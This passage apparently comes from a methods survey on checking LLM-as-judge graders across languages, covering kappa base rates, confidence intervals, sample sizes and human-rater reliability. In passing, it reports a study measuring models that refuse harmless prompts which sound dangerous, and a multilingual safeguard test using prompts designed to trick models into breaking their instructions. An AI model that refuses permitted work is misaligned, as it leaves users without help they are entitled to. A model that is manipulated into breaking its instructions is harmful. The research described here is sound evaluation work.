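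The share of each label can also distort comparisons between languages. In *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026), three graders marked short answers in Kiswahili and English. Pairs of graders agreed on 97.5% to 98.7% of the Kiswahili answers, with kappas of 0.94 to 0.97, and on 92.8% to 96.4% of the English answers, with kappas of 0.77 to 0.90. Solving the kappa formula for $p_e$ gives an expected agreement of roughly 56% in Kiswahili and 65% to 68% in English. If expected agreement had been 56% in English too, the English kappas would have been about 0.84 to 0.92. So about a third of the gap in kappa comes from the mix of right and wrong answers, and the rest is real disagreement. (This assumes that the lowest agreement and the lowest kappa belong to the same pair of graders.)

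Some researchers therefore drop kappa. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement and two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, for validation sets with deliberately uneven labels. With two labels, PABAK is $2p_o - 1$, where $p_o$ is raw agreement. It doesn't collapse when the labels are uneven, but a grader that passes everything gets 0.96 on a set where 98% of the answers are correct. No coefficient can show whether a grader recognises wrong answers if the sample has hardly any. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement next to chance-corrected measures, so readers can at least see when the labels are lopsided.

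### Fu and Liu's study of 25 languages

The base-rate problem affects one of the most cited results on multilingual graders. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested five graders: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Aya Expanse 32B. The datasets covered question answering, maths, translation, summaries and dialogue, in 25 languages in total. The items were parallel, meaning each had the same content in several languages. The graders gave either a correct/incorrect verdict or a score from 1 to 5.

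Fu and Liu tested whether a grader's judgement stays the same when only the language changes. They used Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. The observed agreement is the average over all pairs of languages, and the expected agreement comes from the overall share of each label. They report an average kappa of about 0.3 and conclude that these models are "not yet reliable" for multilingual grading. The averages in their table are lower, at 0.24 for verdicts and 0.17 for scores.

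However, Fu and Liu had the graders judge only reference answers from the dataset, because parallel wrong answers are hard to obtain. A perfect grader would therefore mark every answer correct, and kappa would be undefined (zero divided by zero). A grader that made only a few random errors would have a kappa of about zero.

Take GPT-3.5 on XQuAD, a question-answering dataset with 1,191 items in each of 11 languages. It accepted 97.67% of the answers, and its kappa was 0.1399. The expected agreement is

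$$p_e = 0.9767^2 + 0.0233^2 = 0.954$$

and the observed agreement must have been

$$p_o = 0.954 + 0.1399 \times (1-0.954) = 0.961$$

So GPT-3.5 gave the same verdict in two languages about 96% of the time, which few people would call inconsistent. Kappa was low mostly because the model's few rejections fell on different items in different languages.

The same calculation for other combinations of grader and dataset gives a very mixed picture:

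| Grader and dataset | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Expected agreement | Implied agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering (XQuAD) | 97.7% | 0.14 | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, translation (WMT23) | 92.4% | 0.08 | 86.0% | 87.1% |
| GPT-4o, summaries (WikiLingua) | 65.6% | 0.54 | 54.8% | 79.3% |
| Aya Expanse, maths (MGSM) | 56.3% | 0.19 | 50.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.3, translation (WMT23) | 53.6% | 0.15 | 50.3% | 57.5% |

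GPT-3.5 in the first row and Llama in the last have almost the same kappa, but GPT-3.5's judgments agree across languages 96% of the time and Llama's only 58%. GPT-4o has the highest kappa in the study, 0.54 on summaries, yet its agreement there is lower than GPT-3.5's where kappa is 0.14. This gap between kappa and agreement also helps explain why Fu and Liu found no steady relationship between accuracy and kappa.

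The study still shows real inconsistency. In 13 of the 25 combinations of grader and dataset, the grader accepted fewer than 80% of the reference answers, so the labels were mixed enough for kappa to be informative. Llama's verdicts on translations are barely more consistent than chance, and the base rate doesn't explain this. Some rejections may have been right, though, because reference answers can be poor. GPT-4o rejected about a third of the reference summaries and tended to reject the same ones in different languages, as one would expect if those summaries were weak.

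The results for individual languages are also worrying. The graders' English verdicts matched their verdicts in Spanish and German better than those in low-resource languages, and one kappa between Telugu and English on maths was only 0.002. Extreme base rates are a less likely explanation for the low kappa on maths, where acceptance rates ranged from 56% to 85%, although Fu and Liu don't give the rate for each language.

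They also found that larger models were not reliably more consistent, and that asking GPT-4o to explain its scores raised its kappa on XQuAD from 0.25 to 0.32. As a remedy, they propose a majority vote of the three open-weight graders, which they compare with the worst of the three. The vote had a higher kappa for verdicts than the best of the three on only two of the five datasets.

All five graders are now several generations old, so none of these figures describes a current model, but the study design has remained in use longer. Mehrabi and colleagues also used mainly reference texts, and their Fleiss' kappa again fell towards zero despite substantial raw agreement. They recognised that the lopsided scores caused this. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) also uses Fleiss' kappa but reports accuracy with it, because a grader can be consistently wrong. Its basic grader had a kappa of 0.55 and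 56% accuracy on one dataset, and a kappa of 0.24 and 74% accuracy on another.

### Three remedies and what they cost

Sampling evenly across quality bands gives every language a wide spread and enough weak answers to test the grader on. Burkert and colleagues did this separately for high-, medium- and low-resource languages. The correlations between the graders' average and the linguists' average were 0.80, 0.77 and 0.78, and it is unlikely that a difference in spread masks a large gap between the groups. The graders only compared English with English, so these results are not evidence that they can read Khmer or Tigrinya. For yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent is to include equal numbers of right and wrong answers. M-GATE's separate grammar test does this, with 50 sentences that contain an error and 50 that don't in each language.

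Bad answers may be hard to find in a language that models handle well. M-GATE had more than 80 model configurations to draw on, some of them weak. Other researchers may have to damage good answers on purpose, but artificial mistakes can be easier to spot than natural ones. Harder prompts are a better source if they lead models to write worse answers. Burkert and colleagues found that the average scores of four strong models spanned 0.18 points on all 100 sentences and 0.26 on the hardest 50.

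The main drawback of an even sample is that it doesn't represent ordinary use. Burkert and colleagues note that most round trips normally score near the top, and they call their balanced sample a more stringent test. That is plausible for absolute error, since graders find middling answers harder. But the wider spread raises correlation, so the test is less stringent by that measure. Scores spread evenly from 1 to 5 have a standard deviation of about 1.15. If the standard deviation in ordinary use were 0.7, their overall correlation of 0.78 would fall to 0.60 under the range restriction formula.

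Averages change too. Suppose 80% of ordinary answers belong in the top band and the rest are divided equally among three lower bands. The grader is accurate on average in the top band and 0.6 points too generous in the others. An even sample gives an average gap of 0.45 points, but in ordinary use the gap is only 0.12. Researchers can correct this by weighting each band by its share of ordinary answers:

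$$\text{average gap} = \sum_b w_b\, g_b$$

where $w_b$ is the share of band $b$ and $g_b$ is the average gap within it. The price is precision. With 100 items, 25 per band, the top band has a quarter of the items and 80% of the weight. If errors vary about equally in every band, the weighted result is about as precise as one from 40 items drawn at random.

If researchers only want to know whether the grader does better in one language than another, they can just match the spread of gold scores across languages. They can pick items so that the gold scores have the same distribution in each language, or use the formula to adjust all the correlations to one standard deviation. Picking items discards some of the human scores, and the language with the narrowest spread limits how much spread the others can have. Adjusting keeps all the scores but relies on the formula's assumptions. Both methods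 also require a gold score of 3 to mean the same thing in every language, which is far from certain.

Reports should include the spread and the absolute error beside each coefficient, since doing so takes almost no effort. In the Spanish and Basque example, the average absolute error would be about 0.6 points in both languages, and the two standard deviations would explain why the correlations differ. But a small absolute error can mislead as well. If 90% of the gold scores are 5 and the rest are 4, a program that always answers 5 is off by only 0.1 points on average. Reports should therefore also compare the grader's error with that of the best constant guess in the same language.

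For most projects, the safest plan is to draw a random sample of ordinary answers in each language and add a separate batch of weak ones. The random sample can be used to estimate average quality and pass/fail mistakes, and the weak batch tests whether the grader detects bad answers. Pooling the two in one correlation would bring back the problem with outliers.

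## How many items, raters and models each language needs

Even if the spread of quality is the same in every language, the measured correlations will differ by chance. Suppose a grader's true correlation with human scores, meaning its correlation over an unlimited supply of similar items, is 0.6 in each of ten languages. If researchers check it on 50 items per language, the highest of the ten results will typically be about 0.72 and the lowest about 0.44. Any linguistic explanation of that gap would be wrong, because the gap comes only from which items were sampled.

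### The interval around one correlation

The usual way to express this uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, its errors are lopsided, so the calculation starts with Fisher's transformation:

$$z = \operatorname{artanh}(r) = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r} \qquad\qquad \text{standard error of } z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

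For a correlation of 0.6 on 30 items, $z$ is 0.693 and its standard error is 0.192. The values 1.96 standard errors below and above $z$ are 0.316 and 1.070, and tanh converts these back to correlations of 0.31 and 0.79.

| Items | Interval for a correlation of 0.6 | Interval for a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.31 to 0.79 | 0.62 to 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.39 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.46 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.86 |
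| 300 | 0.52 to 0.67 | 0.76 to 0.84 |
| 1,000 | 0.56 to 0.64 | 0.78 to 0.82 |

*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) lists the slightly different standard errors that rank correlations need. The Spearman standard error is the Pearson one multiplied by $\sqrt{1+r^2/2}$, and the Kendall standard error is $\sqrt{0.437/(n-4)}$. A Spearman correlation of 0.6 on 100 items therefore has an interval of 0.44 to 0.72.

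Rules of thumb for sample size usually assume a particular use. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels per condition for correcting a grader's scores. That may be enough for correction, but 30 items are too few to measure a correlation.

Another popular sample size is 250, which comes from *At what sample size do correlations stabilize?* (2013). Schönbrodt and Perugini simulated samples that grew one case at a time and recorded when the correlation came within 0.10 of the true value and stayed there. The 250 is for psychology, where a typical correlation is about 0.2. For a correlation of 0.6, 80% of the simulated samples had settled by 104 cases and 95% by 202.

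Schönbrodt later corrected a misplaced parenthesis in the original code (nicebread, *corEvol*). The published figures hold for a tolerance of 0.10 in the correlation itself. The intended tolerance was 0.10 in $z$, which makes the 80% figure about 260 whatever the correlation. With either tolerance, researchers who watch the correlation as human scores come in shouldn't stop collecting scores as soon as it looks good.

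### Telling two languages apart

Comparing two languages takes many more items, because both correlations are uncertain. With $n$ separate items in each language, a two-sided test at the 5% level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), the required number is

$$n = 3 + 2\left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{z_1-z_2}\right)^2$$

| True correlations | Items needed in each language |
|---|---|
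| 0.5 and 0.7 | about 158 |
| 0.6 and 0.8 | about 100 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | about 760 |
| 0.6 and 0.7 | about 520 |
| 0.7 and 0.8 | about 300 |
| 0.8 and 0.9 | about 115 |

Most validation samples are too small to detect a difference of 0.1 unless both correlations are high.

Extra items in English can only partly make up for a shortage in another language. To tell a correlation of 0.7 in one language from 0.5 in the other with 100 Basque items, researchers would need about 390 English ones. With 80 Basque items, no number of English items would be enough.

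An equal split is the most efficient for this comparison, but not necessarily for other uses. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calculates how many human reviews a study needs when it combines them with a grader's scores. The design puts more reviews where the grader predicts human scores poorly, which in multilingual work will often be in the low-resource languages.

### When to use a bootstrap

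Fisher's method assumes that the items are independent and that the two sets of scores jointly follow a normal distribution. Scores from 1 to 5 can't meet the second assumption exactly, and they are far from meeting it when most of them are 5. The interval can then be too narrow, and collecting more items doesn't necessarily fix it.

The main alternative is the bootstrap, which draws $n$ items at random with replacement from the validation sample, calculates their correlation, and repeats this a few thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95% of these correlations.

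Ruscio (2008), in *Constructing Confidence Intervals for Spearman's Rank Correlation with Ordinal Data*, tested these intervals on scores with four or five categories. Earlier simulations had found that 95% intervals calculated by formula often contained the true value less than 90% of the time. Bootstrap intervals were usually at least as good as the formula intervals. In one example with 50 cases, the true correlation was 0.50 but the sample's was 0.72. The formula gave an interval of 0.53 to 0.85 and the simple bootstrap gave 0.53 to 0.86, so both missed the true value. A bootstrap that corrects for skew gave 0.49 to 0.84, which included it.

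Bootstrapping doesn't make up for a small sample, though. DelosReyes and Padilla (2021), in *Estimation of Correlation Confidence Intervals Via the Bootstrap*, found it acceptable for Pearson correlations if one of the variables was normally distributed or there were more than 200 cases. Human scores and grader scores are usually both far from normal, so 200 items per language is a reasonable target. Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items, but based on simulations of average scores and differences between them, not correlations.

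Several outputs per prompt are a separate problem, because a confusing prompt can affect all of its outputs. As a rough guide, if each prompt has $m$ outputs and the errors within a prompt have a correlation of $c$, the sample is worth only

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)c}$$

independent items. With 20 prompts, five outputs each and $c = 0.3$, 100 items are worth about 45. The interval for a correlation of 0.6 widens from 0.46–0.71 to about 0.37–0.76.

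A bootstrap can account for this by drawing whole prompts, each with all of its outputs. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), which tests graders of voice assistants, draws whole sessions, so that a session's eight scores stay together. For parallel items, the bootstrap should draw all language versions of an item together. The two-language formula above doesn't apply here because the correlations in the two languages are not independent.

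### System-level correlations depend on the number of models

A system-level correlation has one data point per model, however many answers each model wrote. If a grader's correlation is 0.9, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval reaches 0.7 with about 14 models and 0.8 with about 31. Few multilingual studies include that many models.

Deutsch and colleagues calculated such intervals for ROUGE-2, a word-matching metric for summaries. On a dataset with 16 summarisation systems and 100 articles, the interval for ROUGE-2's system-level Kendall correlation with human scores was −0.09 to 0.84, so ROUGE-2 could be ranking from 9% to 54% of the pairs of systems wrongly. On a dataset with 58 systems and fewer inputs, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

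They compared three bootstraps, which resample the inputs, the systems or both. They used each one to calculate a 95% interval from half the data, then counted how often the interval contained the correlation in the other half. For system-level Pearson correlations on three datasets, it did so 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only inputs, 76% to 81% when they resampled only systems, and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. Intervals from Fisher's method contained the correlation 72% to 87% of the time.

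A correct 95% interval would contain the correlation in the other half only about 83% of the time, because that correlation has its own sampling error. These figures should therefore be compared with 83%, but Deutsch and colleagues compare them with 95% and conclude that redrawing both is best. Measured against 83%, redrawing both gives intervals that are too wide on two of the datasets, and Fisher's method does quite well on the same two. Redrawing only inputs is still clearly too optimistic if the grader will be used on new models, and is the right choice only when the claim is about the particular models in the sample.

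The benchmark built on Japan's national school tests is an extreme case of too little data. Its system-level correlations between GPT-4o's marks and human marks are based on only 11 models. Fisher's method gives confidence intervals of 0.65 to 0.97 for science, 0.00 to 0.88 for maths and −0.60 to 0.60 for Japanese.

Even the wide interval for Japanese is hard to trust. On the four open questions, GPT-4o gave every model either 0% or 25%, so a single mark can change the correlation a lot. If it had accepted one more answer each from GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing two of its 44 marks, the correlation would have been 0.51 instead of zero. Leaving out Gemma 3 12B instead would have made it −0.50. *Human-Grounded Multimodal Benchmark with 900K-Scale Aggregated Student Response Distributions* describes the near-zero correlation as not meaningful.

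"Japanese" is a school subject here as well as a language. The science and maths tests were also in Japanese, so the correlation of 0.90 in science is equally a result about grading Japanese text. The three figures would not be a comparison between languages even if the tests had had hundreds of questions.

### Many languages mean many tests

Ten languages make 45 pairs. If the grader is equally good in all ten and researchers test every pair at the 5% level, they will find at least one "significant" difference about 60% of the time.

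The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. Each test is then stricter and needs a larger sample. Telling a correlation of 0.7 from one of 0.5 takes about 158 items per language for a single planned comparison, 260 if nine languages are each compared with English, and 335 for all 45 pairs. Arawjo recommends less conservative corrections when the comparisons share items, as they do with parallel items. Deciding in advance which comparisons matter also helps.

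A single test of whether the languages differ at all is a good first step. For $k$ languages with separate items, calculate

$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{k}(n_j-3)(z_j-\bar z)^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $z_j$, weighted by $n_j-3$. If all the true correlations are equal, $Q$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. For ten languages, a value above 16.9 is significant at the 5% level. Below that, there is little reason to explain why one language came first and another last.

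### Showing that two languages are equal

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there isn't one. With 30 items per language, a test would miss most differences that matter.

The study of voice-assistant graders has this problem. It compares the grader's correlation with humans to the correlation among humans, and finds that the two intervals overlap for seven of the eight qualities. It treats this as evidence that the grader is on a par with a human rater. For accent handling, however, the interval was −0.01 to 0.29 among humans and −0.12 to 0.17 for the grader. These intervals are consistent with equal performance, but also with humans agreeing slightly with each other and the grader not agreeing with them at all.

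An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim of equality. Researchers first choose a margin $\delta$, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then calculate a 90% interval for the difference:

$$(z_1-z_2) \pm 1.645\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1-3}+\frac{1}{n_2-3}}$$

If the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference between the correlations lies between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, the correlations can be called equivalent. The interval is 90% because this check is equivalent to two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

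Suppose a project can accept a drop in correlation from 0.7 to 0.6, but no more. In transformed units, $\delta$ is $0.867 - 0.693 = 0.174$. Suppose also that the grader has a correlation of 0.70 in English and 0.66 in Basque, with 100 items in each. The interval for the difference is −0.16 to 0.31, so the test shows neither a difference nor equivalence. With 600 items per language and the same correlations, the interval would be −0.02 to 0.17, just inside the margin.

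If the true correlations are equal, this test needs about 570 items per language for 80% power. A team that only wants to know whether Basque is worse than English can check just one end of the interval, which lowers the number to about 410.

Researchers have to base the margin on the intended use and set it before they see the results. Otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to pass. For example, *Links between problem gambling and spending on booster packs*, a study of collectible card games, used bounds of −0.2 and 0.2 to test whether a correlation was negligible. The bootstrap interval for packs bought in physical shops was −0.003 to 0.155, which passed but would have failed with bounds of −0.1 and 0.1.

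### Does agreement drop outside English?

*Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) relies on a grader being equally good in several languages. The study measured how much helpfulness models lose through safety training. In English and five other languages, four open-weight models and modified versions that rarely refuse answered harmless prompts that sound dangerous. GPT-5-mini then chose the more helpful answer. For Gemma 3 27B, it preferred the modified version more often in the other languages than in English, by an average of 19.3 percentage points. The gap was 10.9 points for Qwen 2.5 72B, close to zero for Llama 3.3 70B and reversed for Qwen3 32B.

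To check the grader, one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese judged about 100 pairs of answers. Yoon and colleagues conclude that agreement "does not drop for non-English languages". They don't report intervals, but a good approximation to the standard error of kappa is

$$\frac{1}{1-p_e}\sqrt{\frac{p_o(1-p_o)}{n}}$$

with $p_o$ and $p_e$ as in the formula for kappa. Here $p_e$ is 35% to 37%.

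| Language | Pairs | Same verdict | Kappa | 95% interval | Opposite winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 98 | 77.6% | 0.657 | 0.53 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Korean | 98 | 76.5% | 0.627 | 0.49 to 0.76 | 9 |
| Chinese | 96 | 77.1% | 0.646 | 0.52 to 0.78 | 7 |

The kappas are very close, but the 95% interval for the difference between English and Korean is −0.15 to 0.21, so the data are consistent with no drop or a substantial one. Korean and Chinese would both pass a one-sided test with a margin of 0.2, since the drop is unlikely to exceed 0.18 for Korean or 0.16 for Chinese. But that margin would let kappa fall from 0.66 to 0.46. Both would fail with a margin of 0.1, and a study would need about 520 pairs per language to have a good chance of passing at that margin.

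The last column of the table matters more for this study than the kappas, because choosing the opposite winner distorts the results more than disagreeing about a tie. Korean had more than twice as many of these reversals as English. The counts are so small that the difference could easily be due to chance, but they are hardly evidence that agreement doesn't drop in Korean.

Yoon and colleagues' better evidence comes from a larger check without human raters. They translated the Chinese, Korean and Thai answers back into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again, with 900 comparisons per language. The share of wins for the safety-trained models changed by less than two percentage points in each language. The gaps are therefore unlikely to arise simply because the grader reads these languages badly, but the check can't show that Korean speakers would make the same choices.

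The intervals in the table also cover only the choice of answer pairs, not the choice of rater. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of 102 claims and with another on 94.1% of 101 different claims, a far bigger gap than any between languages here. If kappa has a standard deviation of just 0.05 across raters, the difference between two languages with one rater each has a standard error of at least 0.07, however many pairs they judge. Using two raters per language, each judging half of the pairs, would require no more judgements and could at least reveal a large difference between the raters.

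Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai had no human check of the grader. Thai is the only one of the six languages the study classes as low-resource.

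## Judging the human scores and the people who gave them

People make errors when they score text, and if they make more in one language, the grader will look worse in that language. In the safety training study just described, one native speaker per language provided the human verdicts. If the Korean speaker had misunderstood the instructions, the grader's agreement in Korean would have fallen even though the grader hadn't changed.

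### How raters' errors lower a correlation

Treat a human score as the quality of the answer plus a random error. The reliability of the gold scores is the share of their variance that comes from the answers. If quality has a variance of $\sigma_T^2$ and the errors have a variance of $\sigma_E^2$,

$$R = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_T^2+\sigma_E^2}$$

Random errors don't make human scores and grader scores rise and fall together, so the numerator of the correlation stays the same on average. But they add variance to the human scores, which increases the denominator. Random variation in the grader's own scores, such as different scores for the same answer on different runs, has the same effect. Spearman's attenuation formula combines the two:

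$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_{\text{gold}}\,R_{\text{grader}}}$$

Suppose a grader has a true correlation of 0.8 with quality in both Spanish and Basque, and always gives the same answer the same score, so its reliability is 1. If the gold scores have a reliability of 0.9 in Spanish and 0.5 in Basque, the observed correlations are 0.76 and 0.57. With 100 items per language, that difference is statistically significant, and adding items would make it more so. Yet the grader is equally good in both languages, and the whole difference arises because the gold scores are less reliable in Basque.

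Adding raters helps because their random errors partly cancel out. If one rater has a reliability of $R_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of $k$ similar raters:

$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1+(k-1)R_1}$$

The table shows the correlation that a perfectly repeatable grader with a true correlation of 0.8 would get. Using three raters instead of one raises the reliability of the human scores from 0.5 to 0.75, which raises the Basque correlation from 0.57 to 0.69.

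| Reliability of one rater | 1 rater | 2 raters | 3 raters | 5 raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

A language with one rater and a language with three can differ in correlation by more than 0.1 even if all the raters are equally good.

If two raters are about equally good and make independent errors, the correlation between their scores estimates the reliability of one rater. These correlations vary a lot between datasets. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reports averages for four datasets with numerical scores: 0.77 for features of skin lesions, 0.74 for summaries, 0.67 for the star ratings of restaurant reviews and 0.41 for the quality of prompts. Even a perfect grader could only reach a correlation of 0.64 with a single rater whose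 reliability is 0.41.

Range restriction also lowers reliability, so a low value doesn't always mean that the raters are careless. In M-GATE, for example, the linguists' scores correlated less within narrow bands of quality.

### Correcting for attenuation

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{R_{\text{gold}}\,R_{\text{grader}}}}$$

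In the Spanish and Basque example, it brings both correlations back to 0.8. It can also show that noisy human scores are not to blame. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), nine people scored 300 answers by a small, old model, GPT-2, from 0 to 100. Their scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, so by the Spearman–Brown formula the average of all nine has a reliability of 0.996. The graders were repeatable too: Llama 3 8B gave the same score in all three runs for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so for 92.3%. Yet their correlations with the human averages were only 0.275 and 0.340, and correcting them changes almost nothing. These graders were consistently poor. (A correlation of 0.967 between people is far above the figures from Calderon and colleagues. Anyone who gets such a result should check that the raters really worked separately.)

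Correcting the correlation for unreliability in the human scores assumes that the raters' errors are independent of the grader's. If raters can see the grader's score before they give their own, some will adjust their scores towards it, and the observed correlation will be too high. Dividing by the square root of the reliability then raises it further.

The corrected correlation is also unstable when reliability is low. Suppose two raters correlate at 0.3 over 100 items, and the grader correlates at 0.4 with one of them. The corrected correlation is 0.73. But the 95% interval for the reliability runs from 0.11 to 0.47, and those two values give corrected correlations of 1.21 and 0.58. A correlation of 1.21 is impossible, and this range doesn't include the sampling error in the 0.4. With human scores this noisy, we can't tell how good the grader is.

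A bias that the raters share is harder to detect, because it looks like reliability. Suppose half the variance in each rater's scores comes from quality, 30% from a liking for long answers that all the raters have, and 20% from random error. The raters correlate with each other at 0.8. Compare three graders with one of these raters:

| What the grader measures | Observed correlation | Corrected correlation |
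|---|---|---|
| Only length | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Only quality, perfectly | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Quality and length, in the raters' proportions | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The correction makes the biased grader look perfect and the perfect one look flawed. Adding raters from the same background wouldn't help, since their scores would only measure the shared bias more precisely. A paper that corrects its correlations should therefore also report the uncorrected ones and the reliability in each language.

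### Why raters differ between languages

The number of raters often depends on who is available. In the MEDAL study of chatbot dialogues, German and Spanish had one annotator each. One score per item gives no way to estimate reliability, so it is worth having a second person score at least part of the sample.

Expertise also varies between languages. A project may be able to hire specialists in English but have to accept any fluent speaker in a smaller language, or the other way round. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how much expertise can matter, using a dataset in which two crowd workers and two screened experts had compared the same pairs of answers. On the 2,885 pairs where the two members of each group agreed with each other, the groups gave different verdicts 23.6% of the time and named opposite winners 9.2% of the time.

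Some of this must be noise rather than a real difference between experts and crowd workers. Over the whole dataset, the two experts disagreed half the time, so two pairs of experts would also sometimes reach opposite verdicts. Still, three graders agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Jha doesn't know why. If a study used crowd workers for English and experts for Basque, a grader could look several points better in English for this reason alone.

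The six models in the dataset ranked in the same order whichever group was chosen. But Jha estimates that with ten models spread over the same range of win rates, there would be an 86% chance of at least one changing places.

A rater's dialect and country can also matter. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of model safeguards in which Canada's institute handled Cantonese. The prompts used the Hong Kong variety, but the evaluation applied the legal and cultural context of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether models would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had already expired in Canada. The Farsi prompts were in formal language, which differs substantially from what people would type in a chat. The Farsi evaluation also did not include speakers of the related varieties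 Dari and Tajik.

### People and GPT-4 in ten Indian languages

When a grader agrees poorly with human raters, one way to find out whether the raters or the grader are responsible is to compare that agreement with how well the raters agree with each other. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) did this for ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 prompts in each language, and 12 to 20 models answered them. Three trained native speakers and GPT-4 judged each item. GPT-4 is long outdated, but the study is still one of the largest of its kind, with about 90,000 human judgements.

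| Task | Prompts | Kappa among people | Kappa between people and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two answers | Cultural | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Choosing between two answers | Other | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Scoring single answers | Cultural | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Scoring single answers | Other | 0.49 | 0.37 |

When choosing between two answers, GPT-4 agreed with people less on cultural prompts, but people also agreed with each other less, so much of the drop may come from the difficulty of the prompts. Difficulty doesn't explain the drop for scores of single answers, because people agreed with each other almost equally well on both kinds of prompt, while GPT-4's kappa with people was 0.13 lower on the cultural ones.

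For individual languages, Watts and colleagues describe the kappas in words and a chart, and give numbers for the agreement between the human and GPT-4 rankings of the models.

| Language | GPT-4's agreement with people on pairs, compared with agreement among people | Kendall correlation, ranking from pairs | Kendall correlation, ranking from scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | Lower, and very low | 0.66 | 0.43 |
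| Gujarati | Lower | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Hindi | Not lower | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Kannada | Not lower | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Malayalam | Lower | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Marathi | Lower, and very low | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Odia | Lower | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Punjabi | Lower, and very low | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Tamil | Lower | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Telugu | Lower | 0.70 | 0.91 |

With so few models per language, sampling error could explain most of the differences between the Kendall correlations, though probably not the difference between 0.43 for Bengali and 0.91 for Telugu. When scoring single answers, people agreed with each other about equally well in every language, but GPT-4's agreement with them was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Noisy human scores are therefore unlikely to explain the low agreement in those two languages. GPT-4 may have been worse at grading in them, but the items may also have been harder to grade, since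 the prompts were not translations of each other and some of the models differed between languages.

Hindi and Kannada are less impressive than they look. Watts and colleagues compared GPT-4 with the combined verdict of three people, which is less noisy than the verdict of any one person. The kappa among people compares single raters. If the grader were exactly as good as another rater, its correlation with the average of $k$ raters would be

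$$\sqrt{R_1 R_k}$$

If single raters correlate with each other at $R_1 = 0.5$, a fourth person's scores should correlate at about 0.61 with the average of three raters. A grader that reached only 0.5 against that average would be noticeably worse than a fourth person. Kappa follows a different formula, but comparing the grader's agreement with the average to the agreement between single raters also favours the grader.

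Even a like-for-like comparison can mislead. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used a grader to sort what happened to the model's original claim into four categories. It reports a kappa of 0.52 between the grader and a single expert, against 0.54 between two people, and suggests that the difficulty lies largely in the categories and not in the grader. But on responses where both people chose the same category, the grader agreed with them only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four categories into two raised that to 85.2%. A grader that made the same kinds of errors as a person should do well on the cases people find clear, so the grader seems to be at fault too.

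In PARIKSHA, people and GPT-4 both tended to prefer the longer answer, people slightly more so, and some of their agreement may come from this shared bias. It also helps to compare the instructions given to each. PARIKSHA told its raters to mark an answer 1 if it contained a hallucination, meaning an invented fact, and 0 if it didn't, but told GPT-4 to do the reverse. The researchers presumably reversed one of the scales before comparing the scores. If they hadn't, the measured agreement would have been far too low.

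### The ten-language joint test

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) ran the test of model safeguards mentioned above, and Vij and colleagues describe it more fully. Two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, answered prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, and prompts designed to trick them into breaking their instructions. The grader, a third model, classified each answer by whether it was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and people then did the same.

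| Language | Grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less |

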